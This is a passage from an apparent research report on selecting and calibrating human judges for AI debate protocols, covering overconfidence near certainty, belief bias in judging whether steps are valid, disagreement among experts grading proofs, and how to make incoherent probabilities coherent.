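Choosing judges for their calibration makes sense only if well-calibrated people stay well calibrated over time and on other subclaims. The older studies that Winman and colleagues review suggest that this is partly true. People who were overconfident about general knowledge also tended to be overconfident about eyewitness memories and, to a small extent, about a physical skill. Klayman and colleagues (1999) found stable differences between people, but the same person's overconfidence varied considerably with the type of question. Jonsson and Allwood (2003) found some stability over time, but large differences between subject areas.

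Accuracy is more clearly stable than calibration. Himmelstein and colleagues split each tournament season in half and found that accuracy in the two halves correlated at about 0.4 for volunteers and 0.5 to 0.7 for paid workers. But someone can stay accurate by knowing a lot about politics, so these figures don't show that calibration is stable.

Short quizzes make it hard to detect whether a person's overconfidence is stable. The paid workers answered 15 true-or-false questions about politics, and their overconfidence had a standard deviation of 15 points. If people get two-thirds of the answers right, luck alone can produce a standard deviation of about 12 points, so it is unsurprising that overconfidence on this quiz correlated only weakly (about −0.13) with forecasting accuracy.

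The proposed comparison of subclaims chosen by debaters with a random sample could also show whether a judge's calibration carries over to debate, if the same judges assess both sets. With different judges for each set, differences between the judges could look like differences between the subclaims. *Time preference effects in forecasting* (2026) avoids this problem by comparing each of 202 forecasters' calibration on two types of question.

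### Tests or a track record?

Past performance is usually a better guide than traits. Himmelstein and colleagues used each to predict accuracy on later questions:

| Basis for prediction | Volunteers | Paid workers |
|---|---|---|
| Traits only | 0.22 | 0.21 |
| Past performance only | 0.41 | 0.55 |
| Both | 0.39 | 0.54 |

Adding traits to a track record didn't improve the predictions. Traits were useful at the start, but past performance became the better predictor after only about 20 questions.

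In *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations*, Karvetski, Huang and colleagues (2026) found an even stronger link in the earlier tournament, with a correlation of 0.70 between accuracy in one season and accuracy in the next. Part of this may reflect persistence rather than skill, because they multiplied each forecaster's accuracy by the share of questions answered.

Another method tested requires no track record from the candidate. A language model rated forecasters' written explanations for sixty patterns of reasoning, such as using past frequencies or oversimplifying. The combined ratings, averaged over a season, correlated at 0.55 with accuracy. Human raters were less reliable and strongly favoured long explanations, although length was almost unrelated to forecast accuracy. Organisers who interview potential judges could make the same mistake.

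None of these comparisons isolates calibration, but the figures from Uppsala allow a rough calculation. Overconfidence there had a standard deviation of 9 points. Luck on 100 questions would by itself produce a standard deviation of about 5 points, which leaves about 8 for real differences between people, because the squares of the two add up to the square of the total. On these assumptions, about seven checked answers would predict a person's underlying overconfidence as well as the numeracy tests did, with a correlation of about 0.4. Twenty would raise the correlation to about 0.6.

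Every candidate can assess the same twenty subclaims from real debates, so organisers need to verify only one set of correct answers. They would have to replace the subclaims once the answers leak.

*The Forecasting Proficiency Test* similarly combines mental tasks with real forecasting questions. The one-hour test explains 75% of the variance in forecasting accuracy, and people who score in the top fifth forecast about as well as superforecasters, the exceptionally accurate forecasters from earlier tournaments. In an earlier version of the test, the mental tasks alone explained about 40%, according to a post on the blog *Telling the Future*. But nobody knows how well the test would predict calibration on subclaims from a debate.

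### What choosing the top fifth would achieve

Suppose 100 people apply to be judges and the organisers take the 20 who score highest on a test. If the scores follow a bell curve, those 20 will average 1.4 standard deviations above the mean. If test scores have a correlation of 0.3 with calibration, the expected advantage in calibration is 0.3 × 1.4, or 0.42 standard deviations.

| Correlation between test and calibration | Average advantage of the top fifth | Share of the top fifth with below-average calibration |
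|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 standard deviations | 44% |
| 0.3 | 0.42 standard deviations | 33% |
| 0.6 | 0.84 standard deviations | 16% |

In Uppsala, an advantage of 0.42 standard deviations would mean about 4 points less overconfidence. That would be enough to remove the average participant's overconfidence, but a recalibration curve could do the same without excluding anyone. The correlation between numeracy and resolution was 0.18, so the advantage in resolution would be only 0.25 standard deviations.

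These calculations assume that a test works equally well for strong and weak candidates, but most of the tests are better at identifying weak ones. Merkle and colleagues' tests generally gave more information about people of below-average ability, and the language model's ratings also separated weak forecasters from average ones better than they separated average ones from the best. A third of superforecasters scored below the top quarter on the Forecasting Proficiency Test, so a cut-off at that level would have excluded them. It makes more sense to use a short test to reject the weakest candidates and then choose among the rest by their answers to checked subclaims.

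Selecting judges by numeracy or Raven's matrices scores also changes the makeup of the group. Women made up 62% of the Uppsala sample and scored slightly lower on numeracy, so taking the top fifth by numeracy would reduce their share to roughly 52%. Taking the top fifth on Raven's matrices would make the group about five years younger on average. Judges with similar backgrounds may make the same mistakes, which reduces the benefit of combining their answers.

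For subclaims that depend on values, a less varied group of judges could change the answer itself. Numerate people aren't especially qualified to say whether one and a half fewer migraine attacks a month matters to patients. If the judges' answers define what counts as correct, choosing judges by numeracy would give less say to many of the patients the drug is for.

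## Probabilities close to zero or one

A judge who is well calibrated over most of the scale can still be badly miscalibrated near zero or one. Estimates of 98% and 99.9% look similar, but they correspond to odds of 49 to 1 and 999 to 1. A calibrated judge is wrong about one subclaim in fifty at 98% and one in a thousand at 99.9%. Moving from 98% to 99.9% takes about as much evidence as moving from 50% to 95%, since both multiply the odds by about twenty.

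### Scores at the ends of the scale

Whether this difference shows up in a judge's score depends on the scoring rule. Suppose 98% of a large group of subclaims are true, and the judge gives each of them 99.9%. Compared with reporting 98%, the expected Brier penalty is (0.999 − 0.98)², or about 0.0004. The expected logarithmic penalty is

0.98 × ln(0.98/0.999) + 0.02 × ln(0.02/0.001) ≈ 0.041.

Other errors of about two points have the same Brier penalty but very different logarithmic ones:

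| Share true | Report | Extra Brier penalty | Extra logarithmic penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 51.9% | 0.0004 | 0.0007 |
| 99.9% | 98% | 0.0004 | 0.016 |
| 98% | 99.9% | 0.0004 | 0.041 |
| 98% | 100% | 0.0004 | Unlimited |

Suppose a judge says 99.9% when the correct probability is 98%. Under a Brier rule that pays $8 for a perfect score, this error lowers the judge's expected payment by about a third of a cent. The logarithmic rule penalizes the error nearly sixty times as heavily as an error of the same size at 50%, and about two and a half times as heavily as the reverse error of saying 98% when the correct probability is 99.9%.

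Neither rule is much use when only a few outcomes are known. If twenty independent events each have a 2% chance of happening, there is about a two in three chance that none of them happens, in which case a forecaster who said 0% every time scores better than one who correctly said 2%. A similar problem affected a 2022 tournament on threats to human survival, run by the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI reports that individual forecasters failed to beat a simple prediction of no change. That prediction did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen.

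Organisers would need a judge to assign 99.9% to about 3,000 independent subclaims without error to show, with 95% confidence, that the judge is wrong at most one time in a thousand when reporting that probability.

### How often people are right when they feel certain

Baruch Fischhoff, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein studied near-certainty in experiments in 1977, which Plous describes in *The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making*. Participants answered hundreds of general-knowledge questions with two options, such as whether absinthe is a liqueur or a precious stone, and rated their confidence in each answer from 50% to 100%. When they said 100%, they were right only 70 to 85% of the time.

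People might say 100% only because they don't know how to express being almost sure. Participants in the second experiment therefore gave odds, which have no upper limit. They saw more than a hundred pairs of causes of death, such as leukaemia and drowning. For each pair, they chose the cause that killed more people in the United States and stated the odds that they were right.

| Stated odds | As a probability | Share right | Odds that would have matched |
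|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 1 | 75% | About 75% | 3 to 1 |
| 100 to 1 | 99% | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10,000 to 1 up to 1,000,000 to 1 | 99.99% to 99.9999% | 85–90% | 6 to 1 up to 9 to 1 |

People were fairly well calibrated when they gave odds of up to about 3 to 1. Between 3 to 1 and 100 to 1, their accuracy hardly rose. They were right more often at the highest odds, but when they gave odds that implied at most one error in 10,000 answers, they got at least one in ten wrong.

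Fischhoff and colleagues then checked whether participants had misunderstood odds. They gave a new group a twenty-minute lecture on the subject and a chart for converting odds into probabilities. These participants still stated odds of at least 50 to 1 when about 4 to 1 would have been right, and odds of 1,000 to 1 when 5 to 1 would have been right.

The experimenters then asked 42 people whether they would gamble on the answers they had rated at 50 to 1 or higher, and 39 said yes. Together they would have lost more than $140. In a last version the experimenters actually played the bets, and 13 of 19 people took part. They were wrong on 12% of these answers, although odds of 50 to 1 or higher imply an error rate of at most about 2%. Each would have lost between $1 and $11 if the experimenters hadn't waived the losses. The stakes were small, but people's willingness to bet suggests that they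 believed the odds they had given.

Misleading questions may account for some of these errors, but probably not all. When Gigerenzer and colleagues tested students on randomly drawn pairs of cities, the students were still wrong on 9% of the answers they called certain. Participants in both studies answered from memory, but the judges in Michael and colleagues' debates had quotations to read and were also overconfident when they gave probabilities above 90%.

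### Forecasters and engineers

Practice at forecasting doesn't reliably prevent overconfidence at the extremes. In the US government tournament, events that volunteers rated 100% likely happened less often (84% of the time) than events they rated 95% likely (90%). Perhaps some people use 100% to mean "yes" without considering how they could be wrong.

When people give ranges instead of probabilities, their ranges also miss the right answer too often. Plous cites a review of studies in which people gave ranges meant to have a 98% chance of containing the right answer. Over nearly 15,000 judgements, the answer fell outside the range 32% of the time instead of 2%.

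NASA's official estimate was that one space shuttle launch in 100,000 would end in catastrophe, but Challenger exploded on the programme's twenty-fifth mission. If the estimate had been right, the chance of losing a shuttle within 25 launches would have been about one in 4,000. The accident is strong evidence that the risk was higher than NASA's estimate, though one event is not enough to measure calibration. Plous asks whether NASA was really that confident or just needed to appear so.

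Criminal convictions are harder to interpret. Hugo Bedau and Michael Radelet documented 350 cases in which American courts, which require proof beyond reasonable doubt, convicted innocent people of capital or potentially capital crimes. Calculating an error rate would also require the number of correct convictions.

The best forecasters don't have much of a track record on very rare events either. Tetlock, Lu and Mellers (2022), replying to critics of the research on superforecasters, explain that it was meant to help intelligence analysts make better probability judgements, not to estimate the risk of extreme events, so it needed questions that could be resolved quickly.

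### Asking for very small probabilities

*Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), an interview with FRI's research director, describes how much the wording of a question mattered when FRI asked the public about human extinction. When asked for the probability of extinction by 2100, members of the public gave 5%, between the superforecasters' 1% and the experts' 6%.

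FRI then gave the same people a list of events with known probabilities, such as dying from lightning (about 1 in 300,000), and asked them to complete the phrase "1 in X". The median answer fell to 1 in 15 million, 750,000 times lower than before.

This second survey changed both the format and the examples, so it can't show which mattered. A follow-up suggests that the examples had some effect. When FRI removed the smallest probabilities from the list, several people chose the lowest number left. They may have meant only that extinction was very unlikely, with no particular number in mind.

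A lower estimate of extinction risk isn't necessarily more accurate. Nobody knows the real probability of extinction, and *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) describes the field as one with slow feedback on accuracy. Karger addresses this by testing estimation methods on questions with known answers. In an interview with Luisa Rodriguez, he asked her how likely an American is to die from a bee or wasp sting. She first guessed less than one in a million. After hearing the figure for lightning, she changed her answer to about 1 in 70,000, and the correct answer is around 1 in 50,000. Karger pointed out that the comparison helped in this case but might not help on average.

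*Input sought on next steps for the XPT (also, we're hiring!)* (Morris, 2023) sets out FRI's plans for more systematic tests. Forecasters would judge whether a risk is higher or lower than a familiar one, and FRI would check whether their answers contradict each other. It would also use simulated worlds in which the true probabilities are known. Stan Pinsent, commenting on the plan, proposed first asking for the order of magnitude, such as between 1 in 100 and 1 in 1,000, and then narrowing the range. By September 2024, a large experiment led by Pavel Atanasov had collected forecasts from a few hundred people. Some ways of asking had produced more accurate answers than others, but Karger didn't yet know whether the difference would last.

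For subclaims about drug trials, the obvious comparisons are error rates from earlier reviews. For example, organisers might tell a judge that specialists found a serious flaw in one of every forty similar trials. The organisers should choose these figures, because a debater who chose them might greatly change the judge's reported probability without giving any evidence about the trial.

According to *Use and Communication of Probabilistic Forecasts* (2014), Joslyn and Nichols found in 2009 that people understood a weather forecast better as a probability than as a frequency, contrary to earlier research. That experiment tested how people interpret probabilities, so it may be only weak evidence of how well they estimate probabilities themselves.

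In one case from the same review, the direction of the question mattered more than the format. People had to decide whether to issue a warning for winds above 20 knots. They made few errors when they saw the probability of winds above that speed, and far more when they saw the probability of winds below it. A judge deciding whether to reject a trial may similarly do better when asked for the chance that the trial is flawed than when asked for the chance that it is sound.

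Asking for a verdict instead of a probability could introduce a different error. *The impact of descriptions and incentives on the simultaneous underweighting and overestimation of rare events* reports that people overestimated the probability of rare events but gave them too little weight when choosing between risky options. Telling people how often the events actually occurred didn't remove the inconsistency, but paying for accurate estimates reduced it. If debate judges behave the same way, a judge might estimate the chance of a rare flaw at 5% when it is really 1%, yet accept trials as if the flaw never occurred.

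### Capping and shrinking reports

Organisers can also adjust reports after collecting them. The simplest adjustment is a cap, which replaces every report above a limit, such as 98%, with that limit.

The 1977 results give a rough idea of how much a 98% cap helps. At the middle of the range in the table, someone who states odds of 100,000 to 1 is right 87.5% of the time. Their expected logarithmic penalty is about 1.06 higher than if they had reported 87.5%, and the cap reduces this excess to about 0.13. The excess Brier penalty falls much less, from 0.016 to 0.011, because 98% is still more than ten points too high.

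The drawback appears when steps really are almost certain. In the next table, each step of an argument independently has a 99.9% chance of being true, and the conclusion holds only if every step is true.

| Steps | Conclusion's actual probability | Probability implied by reports capped at 98% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 82% |
| 20 | 98% | 67% |
| 50 | 95% | 36% |
| 100 | 90% | 13% |

With 35 steps, the capped reports already make a conclusion that is 97% likely look more likely to be false than true. But if the judge reports 99.9% for steps that are really only 98% likely, the last column is correct and the uncapped reports make the conclusion look far too likely. Organisers can't choose between the two columns without knowing how often the judge's near-certain reports are wrong.

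If prover-estimator debate used the judge's probability, capping that probability at 98% would by itself cause an error of two percentage points on every subclaim that is certainly true. In the earlier example, an error of 1.6 points is enough to remove the honest prover's guarantee.

Research on rounding suggests that capping probability estimates discards useful information. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment* (2017) examines how much accuracy is lost when 888,328 forecasts from a geopolitical tournament are rounded. Jeffrey Friedman, a co-author, told the U.S. Holocaust Memorial Museum that forecasters generally gained most from precision when describing very small probabilities, giving the difference between 5% and 2% as an example. This is a reason not to set a cap as low as 95%, though it doesn't establish that anyone can tell 0.1% from 0.01%.

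Fitted shrinkage uses checked answers to decide how far to move each report towards 50%. The linear-in-log-odds model does this with a single slope, which works poorly here. In the second experiment from 1977, a slope of 0.22 would turn odds of 100 to 1 into 73%, which matches how often people who gave those odds were right. The same slope would turn 3 to 1 into 56%, although people who said 3 to 1 were right about 75% of the time. No positive slope changes a report of 100%, because its log-odds are infinite.

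Isotonic regression, which fits a step function that never decreases, avoids both problems. It would correct the tournament volunteers' 95% and 100% reports to the same probability, somewhere between 84% and 90%. But it needs enough checked reports near the ends of the scale, and a judge may have only a few dozen.

Laplace's rule of succession gives a cap on the probabilities a judge should state after making no errors at some level of confidence. If all n answers at that level were correct, the rule puts the chance that the next one is right at (n + 1)/(n + 2), assuming that every level of accuracy was equally plausible at the start. A judge would need 48 correct answers in a row to justify 98%, and 998 to justify 99.9%.

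## Confidence in whether a reasoning step is valid

In experiments, people often accept reasoning steps that don't follow, especially when they already believe the conclusion. A judge's near-certainty that a step is valid may therefore be unwarranted, even though the conclusion either follows from the subclaims or doesn't.

### Truth and validity

A judge can ask two separate questions about a step in an argument. Are the subclaims true? And if they were all true, would the conclusion have to be true as well? If the answer to the second question is yes, the step is valid. Suppose a debater makes this argument in the migraine review:

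1. Every sound trial conceals its allocation.
2. Trial C concealed its allocation.
3. Therefore, trial C is sound.

The step is invalid because a trial can conceal its allocation and still lose half its patients, though both subclaims may be true and trial C may well be sound. *Characterizing belief bias in syllogistic reasoning* (Trippas, Kellen and colleagues, 2018) discusses an argument with the same flaw, which concludes that all roses are flowers because all flowers have petals and all roses have petals.

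A judge who has other reasons to trust trial C might give the conclusion 85% and still put the chance that the step is valid near zero. Confusing whether the conclusion is true with whether the step is valid causes errors when a debate checks subclaims one at a time. If a judge is 90% sure that both subclaims are true and, independently, 80% sure that the step is valid, the argument supports a probability of at least 72% for the conclusion. If the step is invalid, the subclaims don't guarantee the conclusion, however sure the judge is of them.

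In prover-estimator debate, a rule fixed in advance combines the answers on the subclaims into an answer on the claim, so the judge doesn't assess that step. Whoever writes the rule still has to decide whether it suits the argument.

### Believable conclusions

Belief bias is the tendency to accept an argument because its conclusion is believable. Jonathan Evans and colleagues measured it in 1983 with syllogisms, which are arguments with two premises and a conclusion. In one syllogism, the premises were that no addictive things are inexpensive and that some cigarettes are inexpensive, and the conclusion was that some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is true, but it doesn't follow, because the premises could be true even if every addictive thing were a cigarette. The table shows how often people called each kind of argument valid.

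| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 92% | 46% |
| Invalid argument | 92% | 8% |

If half of the arguments are valid, people who judge an argument valid are right 85% of the time when its conclusion is unbelievable, but only 50% of the time when it is believable. The bias toward believable conclusions is sometimes smaller. In *The Effects of Logical Status and Believability on Accuracy in Evaluation Tasks*, people accepted 66% of invalid arguments with believable conclusions and 46% of those with unbelievable ones.

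Psychologists disagree about what causes belief bias. Most theories predict that people reason better about unbelievable conclusions, for example because they look harder for counterexamples. Chad Dubé and colleagues argued instead that people can tell valid from invalid arguments equally well whether or not the conclusion is believable, and that a believable conclusion just makes them more willing to say "valid".

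Trippas and colleagues tested this by pooling 22 studies in which 993 people rated arguments on a six-point scale from "very sure invalid" to "very sure valid". In their model, each argument produces a randomly varying feeling of strength, and the rating depends on which thresholds that feeling exceeds. The next table gives the average strength, on a scale where the lowest threshold is 0 and the highest is 1.

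| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 1.05 | 0.79 |
| Invalid argument | 0.62 | 0.32 |

Validity adds about 0.45 to an argument's perceived strength, and a believable conclusion adds about 0.28. Given how much the ratings vary, a valid argument seems stronger than an invalid one about three times in four, whether both conclusions are believable or both unbelievable. This supports Dubé's view. *Modeling causal conditional reasoning data using SDT* describes a similar result for if-then arguments about topics such as oil prices.

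However, people differed in ways the average doesn't show. In one of the 22 studies, 182 participants also took a three-question test of cognitive reflection. The results of those who got at least one question right imply that they would pick the valid argument from a pair about 84% of the time when the conclusions were unbelievable, but only 74% when they were believable. For those who got every question wrong, the figures are 64% for unbelievable conclusions and 65% for believable ones.

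The dispute affects how organisers could correct a judge's reports. If believability only makes judges more willing to say "valid", separate recalibration curves for believable and unbelievable conclusions would remove much of the error. If it also makes careful judges worse at spotting flaws, recalibration cannot identify the flaws they missed.

Organisers could replace the subject matter with letters so that judges have no beliefs about the conclusion, but judging the logic would still not be easy. When Trippas and colleagues gave online participants abstract arguments about A, B and C, the participants picked the valid one from a pair 64% of the time (guessing would give 50%) and from a set of four 38% of the time (guessing would give 25%).

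### The feeling of rightness

People often decide how carefully to check an answer by how right it feels. Ackerman and Thompson (2017), in *Meta-Reasoning*, review experiments in which people give the first answer that comes to mind, rate how right it feels, and then have time to reconsider. When the feeling is strong, they spend little time rethinking and rarely change the answer. In general, people often keep their first answer even after reconsidering it, so most of those who end up with the correct answer gave it at the start.

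People's confidence in a reasoning step depends partly on how easy it feels. Answers that come to mind quickly feel more right, whether or not they are correct. In one experiment, people saw a problem, such as an equation or an anagram, followed by a proposed solution. They accepted the solution more often when it appeared after 50 milliseconds than after 150 or 300, regardless of whether it was correct. Familiar subject matter also raises confidence, although it can make logical reasoning worse.

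Debaters might exploit this by writing smoothly about familiar topics. But a delay of a fraction of a second is very different from a well-written paragraph, and much of the other evidence on ease is correlational, so it is hard to say how much good prose would raise a judge's confidence in an invalid step.

Feelings of certainty are somewhat informative. Quayle and Ball (1997), in *Subjective confidence and the belief bias effect in syllogistic reasoning*, found that people were more confident in their answers on valid arguments than on invalid ones, whether or not the conclusion was believable. That could help a judge who has accepted a step, but judges may also doubt themselves when they correctly reject one. On trick questions, people who avoid the trap tend to be very confident. *Overconfidence in the Cognitive Reflection Test* suggests they are confident because they noticed the tempting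 wrong answer and overcame it. An opposing debater who points out the trap might give a judge the same advantage.

Training helps with logic much as it does with quizzes. Ackerman and Thompson describe a course on difficult syllogisms that reduced students' overconfidence but didn't help them tell their right answers from their wrong ones. Removing time pressure also reduced overconfidence on logic problems, and this would be an easy change to make for debate judges.

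### How often mathematicians agree

Mathematicians can disagree about whether a proof is valid, though some researchers have claimed that they almost always agree. In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock asked 12 research mathematicians and 18 first-year students to judge six short proofs. The mathematicians, unlike the students, reliably rejected the three that contained clear mistakes. But the mathematicians disagreed widely about the other three, and split six to six on one of them.

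Some objections to that proof concerned what it took for granted. One mathematician couldn't tell how it defined the exponential function and logarithm. Another thought it was probably valid but relied on many hidden assumptions. Written proofs have to leave gaps because a full formal derivation would be impractically long, and readers disagree about how large a gap is acceptable.

Inglis and Alcock suggest that the mathematicians disagreed either because some missed real errors or because they had different standards. *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs* (Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues, 2013) reports a larger study, in which 109 mathematicians judged a single calculus argument and again disagreed substantially. Those who had accepted the argument usually stood by their verdict after seeing an objection to it. This suggests different standards, because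 people who had overlooked a mistake would probably have changed their minds. Applied mathematicians were also more likely than pure mathematicians to accept the argument.

In that study, the mathematicians who rejected the argument were more confident than those who accepted it. This makes sense, because someone who rejects a proof can point to a flaw, while someone who accepts it has only failed to find one. But a confident rejection doesn't show the argument was wrong by everyone's standards.

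The type of argument matters too. Weber and Czocher (2019), in *On mathematicians’ disagreements on what constitutes a proof*, asked 94 mathematicians whether five arguments were proofs. The mathematicians disagreed about a visual argument and a computer-assisted one, but they considered both unusual and knew many colleagues might not share their verdicts. In *The role of authorial context in mathematicians’ evaluations of proof*, nine mathematicians evaluated identical arguments differently depending on whether they thought a colleague or a student had written them.

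A correct verdict can also rest on a bad reason. Weber (2008) cites a study in which six of 13 mathematics students rejected a flawed proof, but only two of the six had a legitimate reason. Recording only the verdicts in a debate would mean counting all six as having found the flaw.

### Grading proofs written by AI

Experts who grade AI-written proofs agree much more about the final answer than about the reasoning. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a collection of research-level problems, several experts independently graded AI systems' work on 43 questions. The table shows how often two graders of the same work agreed, across 144 comparisons.

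| What the experts graded | Agreement |
|---|---|
| Whether the end result is correct | 93.7% |
| Whether the proof shows mathematical insight | 68.9% |
| Whether the proof contains incorrect logic | 66.7% |
| Overall progress from 0 to 3, exact match | 56.2% |
| Overall progress from 0 to 3, within one point | 89.6% |

Agreement of 66.7% on incorrect logic may be little better than chance. If two graders each reported incorrect logic in a random fifth of the proofs, they would agree 68% of the time. The benchmark's primary graders knew their own questions better than these additional graders did, so the primary graders' verdicts are probably more reliable.

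People disagree about students' mathematics as well as about research mathematics and AI-written work. In *Evaluating AI Grading on Real-World Handwritten College Mathematics* (2026), two people used the same detailed marking scheme on 171 answers by college students and gave the same score about 45% of the time.

Other projects settle disagreements before they publish a grade. *QEDBENCH* (2026) used 48 experts, assigned two to each problem where possible, and brought in a third when they disagreed. Its scale gives 0.25 to a proof with a fundamental logical failure and 0.9 to one whose explanation is merely incomplete. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), two experts graded more than 40% of the solutions and discussed any scores that differed by more than one point out of seven. A grade settled by discussion doesn't show how doubtful the case was,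 so organisers who want to measure judges' calibration should keep the original grades and ask for a probability with each one.

A stronger AI model doesn't necessarily settle these disputes. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) tested a rule that passes a proof only if three AI judges all accept it. The rule disagreed with the human grader on 121 of 1,000 gradings. GPT-5.5 then graded 40 of the disputed cases without seeing either verdict, and agreed with the human in 22 and the AI judges in 18. Some disputes were about whether grading standards should allow a proof to cite a classical theorem without proving it.

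Errors also get past initial checks. Scientific American's *Is AI solving proofs—or just dividing our opinions?* (2026) reports that OpenAI initially claimed to have solved six of the ten research problems in the First Proof challenge, but a mathematician soon found a flaw in one solution. The other five seem to have held up. The article also describes AI-written proofs in which every step makes sense but the reader never understands the proof as a whole. Such proofs would suit a debate judge, who sees only one step, as long as the judge can check that step reliably.

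### What an 80% chance of validity means

Under a fixed standard, a deductive step is either valid or invalid, and a perfect reasoner would give it a probability of 1 or 0. A person who says 80% is expressing doubt about their own checking. Calibration works as before, except that we count valid steps instead of true subclaims.

The right number depends on how good the judge is at finding flaws and how common flaws are. Suppose 70% of steps are valid, and the judge catches 60% of the flaws and never faults a valid step. If the judge finds nothing wrong, the probability that the step is valid is

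0.7 / (0.7 + 0.3 × 0.4) = 85%.

If a second check with an independent 60% chance of catching any flaw also found none, confidence that the step is valid would rise to 94%. Rereading the step may not raise confidence at all if the judge overlooks the same flaw again. To justify 99% confidence after a single check, the judge would have to catch almost 98% of flaws.

Now suppose that debaters choose the steps, and only 30% of those they choose are valid. The same judge, after the same check, should report 52%. The judge might feel equally certain in both cases, since reading the step is the same.

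Some of a judge's doubt may be about how much proof a step needs, rather than whether it contains an error. One judge may say 80% because they might have missed a mistake, and another because they expect 80% of mathematicians to accept a gap in the step. The second judge is predicting how people will answer, like Vera in the earlier example. Organisers can reduce this ambiguity by stating which background results a step may use without proof. If the debaters write the step in a formal language, software can check it, and the judge only has to decide whether the formal version means the same as the original.

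### Steps that give only partial support

Most arguments outside mathematics contain steps that aren't strictly valid. If two-thirds of the sound trials of a migraine drug found fewer attacks with the drug, it probably works, but those results could be due to chance. A judge who must call this step valid or invalid has to choose how much support is enough. It would be clearer to ask how probable the conclusion is if the subclaim is true.

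The same probability estimate can reflect two different states of mind. One judge may be confident that evidence like this is right 80% of the time. Another may think there is a 60% chance that the evidence is conclusive and a 40% chance that it is worthless, which would leave the conclusion at 50%. Both should report 80%, because 0.6 × 100% + 0.4 × 50% = 80%. But another hour of checking could move the second judge to 100% or 50%, and would probably not move the first judge much. A protocol for allocating additional judging time would need to distinguish these cases.

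People may not distinguish doubt about whether they checked a step correctly from the strength of the evidence for its conclusion. *Memory, reasoning, and categorization* describes an unsettled debate over whether people use one mental process or two to judge strict validity and to judge how well evidence supports a conclusion.

A debater can make any step valid by adding a subclaim, such as "if two-thirds of the sound trials favour a drug, the drug works". The judge's doubt then moves to whether the new subclaim is true. As a general rule it is false because it will have exceptions, even though the evidence does support the conclusion. Changing "works" to "usually works" makes the rule more plausible, but the step is no longer valid because this drug could be one of the exceptions.

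There is also no obvious set of correct answers for checking calibration on these steps. Organisers could look up older reviews with similar evidence and count how often larger trials later confirmed the conclusion. But the result could depend on whether they include all drugs, only migraine drugs, or only trials that manufacturers paid for. They would have to choose the comparison group before the debate, or each debater would argue for the group that favours their side.

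## Making a judge's probabilities consistent with one another

Some errors in a judge's probabilities are visible even when nobody knows which subclaims are true. A judge who gives 70% to "trial C is sound" and 50% to "trial C is flawed" has made a mistake, because exactly one of the statements is true, so the probabilities should add up to 100%. Organisers can correct such numbers without checking any subclaims, and the corrected numbers will have a lower total error whichever statement is true.

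### Coherence and why people violate it

A set of probabilities is coherent if it obeys the laws of probability. Three of these laws matter most for subclaims:

- If exactly one of several statements must be true, their probabilities add up to 100%.
- "A and B" can't be more probable than A alone or B alone.
- The probability of "A and B" is the probability of A multiplied by the probability of B if A is true.

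People often break these laws. In *Coherent probability from incoherent judgment*, Osherson, Lane and colleagues asked college students for the probabilities of simple and combined weather events, and none gave coherent answers. The adults tested in Uppsala often gave incoherent answers about pairs of statements.

One cause is that people judge each possibility separately and find some support for all of them. Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, gave 50 British intelligence analysts a fictional case about a detained person who belonged to one of four tribes. The analysts knew the size of each tribe and how common twelve characteristics were in it. Half used a standard technique for comparing hypotheses, and their probabilities for the four tribes added up to 177% on average. The other half used whatever method they liked, and theirs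 added up to 154%. Two of the tribes were friendly and two were hostile. When the analysts gave probabilities for just "friendly" and "hostile", the two groups' totals were 95% and 98%.

Splitting a possibility into more specific ones can raise the total probability a judge assigns to it, which psychologists call the unpacking effect. Asking only about a statement and its negation may therefore miss errors that more detailed questions would reveal.

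### Why some coherent set always scores better

The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti showed in 1974 that for any incoherent set of probabilities, some coherent set has a lower total squared error whatever the truth turns out to be. For the judge who said 70% and 50%, one such set is 60% and 40%:

| Probabilities for "sound" and "flawed" | Total squared error if the trial is sound | Total squared error if it is flawed |
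|---|---|---|
| 70% and 50% | 0.3² + 0.5² = 0.34 | 0.7² + 0.5² = 0.74 |
| 60% and 40% | 0.4² + 0.4² = 0.32 | 0.6² + 0.6² = 0.72 |

Suppose a judge gives probabilities of 0.7 and 0.5 to two claims, exactly one of which is true. On a graph of the two probabilities, the coherent pairs lie on the straight line from (1, 0) to (0, 1), and the ends of that line are the two possible truths. The point on the line nearest to the judge's is (0.6, 0.4), and the step between these two points meets the line at a right angle. By Pythagoras's theorem, the squared distance to either end is therefore 0.1² + 0.1² = 0.02 greater from the judge's point than from (0.6, 0.4). That squared distance is the total squared error, so moving to the line reduces the error by 0.02 whichever claim is true.

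With more statements, the line becomes a solid shape whose corners are the possible combinations of true and false, and the nearest point in the shape is closer to every corner than the judge's original point is. Predd, Osherson and colleagues (2007), in *Probabilistic coherence and proper scoring rules*, prove the same result for every continuous proper scoring rule, using a different measure of distance for each rule. Under the logarithmic rule, for example, the judge's numbers become 60.4% and 39.6%. Predd and colleagues also prove the converse, that no other set of probabilities scores better than a coherent set in every case. *Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Domination Results for Proper Scoring Rules* describes later proofs that don't require the total penalty to be a sum of separate scores.

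The guarantee covers only the total squared error, so the error on a single statement can still rise. If trial C is sound, lowering the judge's probability for "trial C is sound" from 70% to 60% raises the squared error on that statement from 0.09 to 0.16. The repair reduces the error on the other statement by more, but that doesn't help a protocol that uses only the first.

### The repair, step by step

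Osherson and Vardi (2006), in *Aggregating disparate estimates of chance*, proposed replacing people's probabilities with the nearest coherent set. For a debate judge, this would take three steps:

1. Choose questions that are logically related to the subclaim, such as its negation, and ask the judge for a probability for each.
2. Write down the laws that connect the answers.
3. Find the numbers that obey those laws and have the smallest total squared difference from the judge's answers.

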